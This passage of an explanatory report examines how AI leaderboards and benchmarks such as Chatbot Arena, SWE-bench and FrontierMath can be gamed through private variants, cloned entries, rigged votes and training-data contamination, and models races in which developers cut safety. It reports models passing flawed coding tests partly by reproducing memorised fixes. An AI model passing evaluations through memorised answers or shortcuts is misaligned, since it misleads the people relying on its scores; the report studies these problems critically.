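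| Disclose which models it has retired | Adopted, through a public list |

The rules deal best with the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A developer that wants a ranking before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes the same terms in its 30 April version, so they were in force by then.

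Since July 2025 Arena has also given less weight to contests between models that appear often. This stops unequal sampling from skewing the ratings, but it doesn't give small developers more data.

The list of retired models addresses another complaint. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions users asked while it was active, but the mix of questions changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 per cent. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through as the mix of questions shifted changed the order of the other three.

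With the "preliminary" label, LMArena warns readers that a new score may be too high, and fresh votes then correct it. The public still cannot see how many variants a developer tried or how the rejected ones scored. Outsiders may also find it harder to repeat the audit. In May 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, but in its current policy it says only that it releases a fraction of its data.

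### Clones

A developer can also benefit from the same luck by publicly entering several near-copies of one model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, show mathematically when this helps the developer. They assume that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is the most favourable case for Arena.

Submitting a copy of a model gives the developer another chance of a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues compare to an extra lottery ticket. The copy also adds a competitor, which shifts all the other ratings slightly and may hurt the original. The researchers prove that this second effect is small, so cloning helps a developer whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of first place. In their simulations, based on Arena's data, some models could climb substantially with one or a few copies.

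The paper proposes a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer must also rank its own models. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. For example, if a developer enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first, but A scores 1493 and B gets a lucky 1507, both receive 1493. If A scores 1507 and B scores 1493, both keep their scores. In either case, the developer's best score is the one A earned, so entering B doesn't improve it. The developer can still gain some advantage because the extra contests affect other ratings, but the upper limit on that advantage halves each time the number of votes per pair quadruples.

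Arena's published policy includes nothing like this proposal. The proposal also depends on every tested model becoming public, so it would not reveal abandoned private variants.

It is hard to tell from the table how much cloning goes on. Anthropic held seven of the top ten places in early September 2026, including two each for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at different settings. Customers can choose between these settings, which is a good reason to list them separately, but each extra entry still gives a company another chance to score high by luck.

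### Rigged votes

People can also manipulate the ranking by voting dishonestly. The blind test protects the ranking only while the models stay anonymous. Singh and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Min and colleagues, which found that dishonest voters could often work out which model had written an answer and then vote for or against it. The researchers judged such attacks to be cheap, but the studies are not evidence that any developer has carried one out.

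Arena limits the number of votes from each IP address and uses tools to block bots. In September 2025 it also began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Small leads make manipulation harder to prevent, because an attacker can change the order at the top by shifting a rating only a few points.

### The money riding on rank

Financial firms treat Arena's ranking as news. MUFG, a large Japanese bank, lists Arena's top five models for each July since 2023 in *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), without error margins. Hemmadi notes that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had begun to climb the leaderboard a few days before the company's success alarmed stock markets in January 2025.

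Arena now earns a lot from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June 2026 the service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate in December. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on use and is not guaranteed to recur.

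The arrangement resembles the World Bank's sale of advice to governments it ranked in its Doing Business index. Arena has less room than the Bank had to alter a score by hand, because the public casts the votes and anyone can inspect the software that calculates the ratings. But the company decides which votes to discard, how often each model appears and how many private variants to accept, and a strict limit on private variants would inconvenience its best customers.

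Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led a $100 million funding round for Arena in May 2025. Arena raised a further $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and Mistral, whose models Arena ranks. There is no public evidence that investors or customers have influenced a rating.

Bets on Arena's table also give people outside the AI companies a reason to rig votes. People make these bets on prediction markets by trading contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Struct's *will any ai model reach 1520 overall arena score* describes a small market, with 58 traders and about $6,000 in trades, on whether any model would reach 1520 by 30 September 2026. On Polymarket, a much larger site, traders have staked millions of dollars on which company will have the top model at the end of a given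 month.

The small market also specified the score with style control switched off, so it would pay out based on a rating raised partly by long, heavily formatted answers.

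## SWE-bench and FrontierMath as targets for AI developers

SWE-bench and FrontierMath use fixed questions and computer grading, so a charming style doesn't raise a model's score the way it can on Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge the answers. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. AI developers quote both scores when they launch models, but auditors have found serious errors in both tests.

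### Repairing software

Each SWE-bench task comes from a fault that someone reported and a programmer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own repair. The repair has to pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the other checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

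The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, often rejected valid fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers on each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026 the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, only six percentage points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

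OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes failures on the benchmark largely to the benchmark itself. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned. For example, one task's tests rejected any repair that lacked a function named get_annotation. Other tests checked for work the task had not requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

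The engineers looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to all 500. It represents 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If those were impossible and the rest sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the record was already close to that. An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth six points of the score, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

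OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. Opus reproduced a programmer's comment from one of the original fixes word for word. Gemini reproduced details of another task and its fix when given little more than the task's ID number. This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the exercise does not show how much contamination raised any model's score. It also does not show that the contamination was deliberate, since any company that trains on public code is likely to include these projects.

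OpenAI stopped reporting its score on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Later in 2026 it audited that one too, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that people examined | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
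| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by a separate review using AI agents |
| Flawed share of the whole test | 16% | 34% or 27% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A score of 80.3 per cent means passing about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 flawed ones. Lenient tests, which accept incomplete repairs, can explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. In the other cases the model presumably guessed an unstated requirement, inferred it from the surrounding code, or had memorised it. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation even though it found less contamination than in the older test and no model could reproduce a complete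 fix.

### Who owns FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped to write it because models could already solve nearly all the problems in older mathematics tests, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The first 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to research that a new doctoral student might do. The best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers had each drawn from weeks of research. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

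A model submits its answer as a short program, and a computer checks the result. The model doesn't have to prove that its answer is correct, so it is very important to keep the answers secret.

OpenAI had paid for the first 300 FrontierMath problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not mention that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. The Decoder reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu later conceded that the group should have pushed harder for openness.

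OpenAI could study FrontierMath questions that its rivals could not. Replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. This promise was the main safeguard, but it would not obviously stop a company from trying several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the best, much as developers do with private variants on Arena.

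Epoch promised to tell future contributors who was paying, and to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. The economist Paul Romer, who had earlier fallen out with the World Bank over Doing Business, objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. A company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, Epoch went further and withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 unpublished problems.

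### From 5 to 97.6 per cent

The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, but the test changed along the way:

| Period | Model | Tier 4 score | Unpublished problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 48 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 41 |
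| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 |

In November 2025 Epoch let models write ten times as much before they had to answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch made a larger change in June 2026, after OpenAI reported finding more mistakes in the problems than it expected. Epoch screened the problems with two AI models, had mathematicians check those the models flagged, and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the full FrontierMath set. It had previously known of errors in only 2 per cent and had conservatively allowed for 10 per cent. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

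A perfect mathematician might therefore have had as few as 29 of the 48 old problems marked right, or 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. So the rise from 38 to 88 per cent in a few months partly reflects the corrections. They can't account for most of the rise from 5 per cent, however, since even the flawed version allowed a score ten times as high.

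### Were the gains real?

If OpenAI had trained on the answers it could see, its models should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch withheld. The results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* allow a comparison:

| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
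|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

All three models did better on the withheld problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the withheld problems in the lower tiers, but Epoch found neither of that model's gaps statistically significant. The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from having access to the other problems. Testing a rival's model on both sets would help show whether they are easier, because no rival has seen either set.

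Two later results make the question less important. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, although Anthropic had no access to the problems. Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which is 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too.

Mathematicians also tried new questions. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. But some correct answers involved less mathematics than the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently skipped much of the work on one problem by finding a 2011 preprint unknown to the problem's author, though the rules allow models to search the literature. Jay Pantone, who contributed several problems, said models had reached two of his answers by unintended numerical shortcuts. But he said Astra's solution to another of his problems, the last in Tier 4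 that no AI had solved, was quite close to his own.

Open problems are a stricter check because they have no known answers that could leak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems before its release, and the headline of 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) credits it with solving five in one day. A model can't produce a new proof by remembering a benchmark, so the rise in mathematical ability was real, whether or not any particular score is reliable.

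It was also smaller than "97.6 per cent" might suggest. Epoch has since built a test from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, explains that a model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the argument. Astra solved two. The low score doesn't discredit the high one, since every earlier attempt on these problems, by people and machines, had failed, but it does show how much harder a problem can be when nobody has yet found a solution.

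The software scores have no equally clean check. The best indirect evidence comes from two kinds of task where memorised answers would not help much. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models build programs nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones, and that they have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on.

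### Training for the test

Developers keep their training budgets private, so outsiders cannot tell how much they spend on practice tasks modelled on benchmarks. The temptation to use such tasks is clear, because an old bug with tests attached can serve as a training exercise as easily as a benchmark question, and public code contains many such bugs.

Epoch AI calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers prioritise high scores while their models lag in the underlying abilities. It suspects that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may concentrate limited resources on a few areas such as coding and neglect many other economically valuable ones. It also cites some evidence that these developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. Epoch AI puts no monetary figure on either point, so the case that benchmarks distort investment rests mostly on reasoning about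 developers' incentives.

Most of the tests measure narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug, solving a mathematics problem or writing a report. Few measure whether a model can do a whole messy job, talk an inexperienced technician through the repair of a factory machine, or learn from practice. Epoch tests learning from practice by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement from one game to the next.

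Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict gaps like these, because effort shifts toward whatever can be measured. But AI developers would probably focus on measurable tasks even without a leaderboard. Much of the training of recent models rewards answers that a computer can check, and tasks with such answers are also convenient for benchmarks. Coding also earns AI companies a great deal of money. Evidence that rankings affect developers' choices would have to be more specific, such as a company paying to train its models on quirks of one test that its customers never encounter.

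### Combining many tests

A composite score reduces what a developer can gain by gaming any single test. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each test counts for between 5 and 15 per cent of the total, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A developer that inflated its score on one test by 20 points would therefore gain between one and three points overall.

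Artificial Analysis also changes the tests. Version 4.0 dropped three that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. By version 4.3, tests with private tasks or answers carried 45 per cent of the weight, up from 40, according to a company post copied by The Code. One general-knowledge test discourages bluffing by giving separate credit for avoiding false answers, and an office-automation test gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a safety rule while doing it.

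The Epoch Capabilities Index uses statistics instead of chosen weights. It combines 41 benchmarks, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, with a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and a steeper slope means that scores change faster around that point. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the known scores, on a scale where GPT-5's capability is 150.

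ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 72 per cent. If its developer pushed that score to 95 per cent, the model's estimated capability from this test alone would be about 159. With nine other scores of similar weight that were not inflated, the overall estimate would rise by only about one point. But Epoch accepts models with as few as four usable scores, and with only four, the same inflation would add more than the two points that separated first place from second in September 2026.

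The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between a benchmark and the index, though the figure is bound to be high because each benchmark feeds into the index. Epoch is unsure why the scores are correlated. A general ability may explain it, or companies may buy training data for every subject that gets tested. In the second case, a composite index would reward preparing for all the tests, which costs more than gaming one but neglects untested abilities just as much.

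Epoch AI admits in its *FAQ* that developers may report only flattering results. To offset this, it runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Like Arena, Epoch has financial ties to companies it ranks. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4, on terms that let Epoch publish any result.

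The two composites ranked GPT-6 Astra differently. It led Epoch's index in September 2026 with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, because of its record in mathematics, although Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 61, five points behind Fable 5.1. A developer gains less from tailoring its work to either index when the other may rank its model lower, but it can still advertise whichever one it leads.

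### New marks for old answers

Scores can also change when only the grading changes. Artificial Analysis uses AI models to grade some answers. When it upgraded these graders in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A much bigger shift took place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of its tests contained 1,324 hard mathematics problems. A model had to end its response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct" so that a program could find the answer. Many models wrote the right answer in some other form and got no credit. The program also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

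Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard, using a better grading program. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Alibaba's Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old program could not read. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, and many models rose by 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

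Under the old scoring, a developer could have gained more places by training its model to produce one sentence than by improving its mathematics. The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same under the new scoring, perhaps because mathematics was only one of several subjects in the total score.

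## OpenAI and Google: does losing first place speed up releases?

A second test can reveal a gamed score, but not whether a developer rushed a release. Blaming leaderboards for racing requires evidence that a company moved a release date or cut testing because it fell in the rankings, rather than because it was losing customers. Reporters have covered three episodes in enough detail to look for such evidence: Google's alarm over ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI's alarm over Gemini 3 in 2025, and a run of Google releases in late 2026.

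### Google, December 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within about three weeks, Google's managers had declared a "code red", Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times. They describe a fear that a chatbot that answers in plain sentences might replace Google's search engine, which was the company's main business and had been how people mostly reached the web for more than 20 years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved some teams to work on AI products, according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022).

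Pichai later said the phrase was not his, though he did not deny that someone had used it. Fortune (2023) adds that Google was caught off guard again the following spring, when Samsung was reportedly thinking of replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones. That contract was worth $3 billion a year.

There is some evidence that Google cut corners. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company had set up a "green lane" to get AI products through fairness and ethics review faster. That counts as racing, but Chatbot Arena did not open until May 2023, so losing first place there could not have been the cause.

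### OpenAI, December 2025

Three years later the roles reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, and it topped Arena with a rating of 1501, the first above 1500, according to Invezz (2025). On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", which Oreskovic (2025) describes as the highest of the company's three alert levels.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. Altman also set up daily calls and encouraged people to switch teams temporarily. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he wanted ChatGPT to be more personalised, faster and more reliable, and to cover a wider range of topics.

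So a rival had taken first place about two weeks before Altman declared the "code red". But Google had also gained 200 million Gemini users in three months, according to the headline of *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users*, and had built Gemini into most of its products. Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 was taking market share too. Some of Altman's aims would also have done little for OpenAI's rank. For example, a chatbot that remembers its user's habits has no advantage in Arena's blind contests.

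The alarm could have done little to speed up the next release. Goldman (2025) reports that, according to the memo, OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week that was already ahead of Gemini 3 in its internal evaluations. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. No company could build such a model in ten days, so the alarm could have affected only the release date and the final checks. It is unclear whether it affected either. OpenAI faced criticism for hasty testing well before Gemini 3. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to examine the company's latest models, compared with several months previously, and linked this to competitive pressure.

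The work OpenAI is known to have postponed was commercial. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the code red would force the company to focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). Moving engineers from advertising to the main product changes the company's priorities but doesn't necessarily make the product less safe.

### Google, October and November 2026

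Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. An earlier one, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 28 October, when only selected users had access. By the time Neon appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both ahead of Carbon. This looks like the pattern leaderboard critics expect, in which a company loses first place and releases a new model within weeks.

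But Neon did not regain first place, and Google is unlikely to have expected it to. It scored 61, one point more than Carbon, and ranked third. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) finds that Neon's main advantages over Carbon were price and speed. It cost $6.44 per task, compared with $7.76 for Carbon, and took about 21 minutes, compared with 36. As a coding agent, it scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 (59 to 58) at less than half the cost per task. Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), likewise advertises "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost.

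Google still used rankings to promote the model. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) lists the results Google cited, including third place on the Intelligence Index, second on another index and first on tests of automation, legal research and tax work.

Google's four releases in seven weeks came about 16 days apart on average. Developing a large model takes far longer, so Google must have worked on several in parallel. The release dates alone do not show how long it tested each one, though it did restrict access to a version of Neon for cybersecurity work.

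| Episode | Commercial pressure | Change in public rank | Company's response | Evidence on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | ChatGPT threatened search | None on Arena, which did not exist | Moved teams to AI products | Faster ethics reviews |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Gemini gained 200 million users | Gemini 3 took first place on Arena | Delayed advertising and agents to improve ChatGPT | Testing time had already shrunk by April 2025 |
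| Google, 2026 | Rivals had stronger models at higher prices | Carbon lost first place | Released a cheaper model that ranked third | Restricted access to the cybersecurity version |

### Racing to the precipice

The theoretical case against leaderboards is independent of these episodes and goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models a race to build the first very powerful AI and finds that teams can be more dangerous when they know how good their rivals are.

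Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

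Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

- Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- Cutting safety just enough to win is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The second is larger whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To keep its lead, the leader must therefore hold its own safety down to Δ/*e*, unless the gap is so wide that it can afford complete safety. With enmity at 0.8, a small and a large gap work out as follows:

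| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage in capability (Δ) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Leader's safety level (Δ/*e*) | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Chance of disaster | 87.5% | 25% |
| Follower's payoff if the leader wins | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Follower's payoff if it cuts safety to win | just under 0.025 | just under 0.15 |

If the leader took full precautions despite the small gap, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.9. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.9 to the follower, compared with 0.2 for losing. The leader would then have to cut its own precautions, and each would keep cutting in response to the other until the leader's safety level fell to 0.125.

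Armstrong and colleagues then compare what happens when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everybody's. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that ability matters more than skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
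|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A public leaderboard moves developers from knowing only their own capability (the third column) towards knowing everyone's (the fourth). In the first setting, this raises the risk. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win and has no need to gamble, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. But if teams know each other's capabilities, any two that are closely matched will gamble, even if both are strong. In the second setting, where the teams are less hostile, the same information lowers the risk.

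Leaderboards often show the small gap that makes the racing model so alarming, since the top AI systems may be only a point or two apart. But the racing model assumes a single race with one prize, which the best team is certain to win. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead compete for customers every month, and a company in third place still sells its product.

### When information lowers the risk

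A later model relaxes the assumption that the best team always wins. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, two states compete to build a dangerous technology and luck plays a part. If their performance after allowing for precautions is *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

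When decisiveness is low, states have much less reason to cut corners, because giving up safety improves their chance of winning only slightly. Public information is then safer than private information, since states relax when they learn that the gap between them is wide and have little to gain from taking risks when they learn that it is narrow. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer until *m* reaches about 6 and more dangerous beyond that.

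They illustrate the argument with two Cold War races. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had four, so accurate public figures might have calmed the race. Sputnik, however, sped up the space race. Its launch in October 1957 showed Americans that a close rival had moved ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to the country's delayed satellite programme. These cases show that both effects are possible, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how often each effect occurs.

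Nobody has measured *m* for commercial AI. First place on the Intelligence Index changed hands within three weeks in autumn 2026 without putting anyone out of business, which suggests that a small lead matters little. It would matter much more if AI systems became good enough at AI research to make a short lead permanent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this danger. In the race it describes, checking on rivals makes the early part safer, but a developer that learns its rival is about to finish may release an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper recommends combining these checks with an agreement to share the prize.

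According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors shows that a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when they are very hostile and lowers it when they are not. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by the same team, a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

The number of competitors matters too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which companies shift towards speed when the same resources are divided among more of them. That pressure would exist even without published rankings.

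### Experiments on falling behind

These models assume that developers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave. Participants played in pairs, each choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

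The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results about rivalry come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

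The finding in the title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players whose own last choice had been unsafe, being ahead appears to have slightly raised the odds. All the players could see the state of the race, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without that information.

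Studies of rank feedback come closer to testing the effect of a leaderboard. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2014), people earned a flat wage regardless of rank. Telling them their rank still raised their average effort. But when the rules allowed it, some paid to sabotage others' work or inflate their own results, and the opportunity for sabotage strongly reduced performance.

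Feedback on rank can also discourage people. In *Rank Incentives*, a three-year randomised trial with furniture salespeople, Barankay (2012) found that those who stopped receiving their rank sold about 11 per cent more. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) found that professional weightlifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks.

If AI developers behave the same way, a leaderboard should put the most pressure on companies in second or third place and might lead those far behind to give up. But the comparison is loose, because the salespeople were learning their own rank with little else at stake, while OpenAI can see its users and revenue every day and, even without Arena, would know it was losing ground.

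### Clauses about rivals

Some developers' safety rules take into account what their rivals release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with such capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

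The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the existing risk. It also promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation.

Critics can reasonably see these clauses as permission to race, but the conditions attached to them limit the damage, at least if companies apply them honestly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader and the follower repeatedly undercut each other on safety. A company that must stay more careful than its rival can lower its safety standards when the rival does, but it cannot undercut the rival.

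Losing first place would not satisfy either clause. Both depended on a rival having dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, and a general leaderboard measures neither. A rival's high rank might at most lead a company to suspect that the rival had crossed a threshold.

### The calls to slow down

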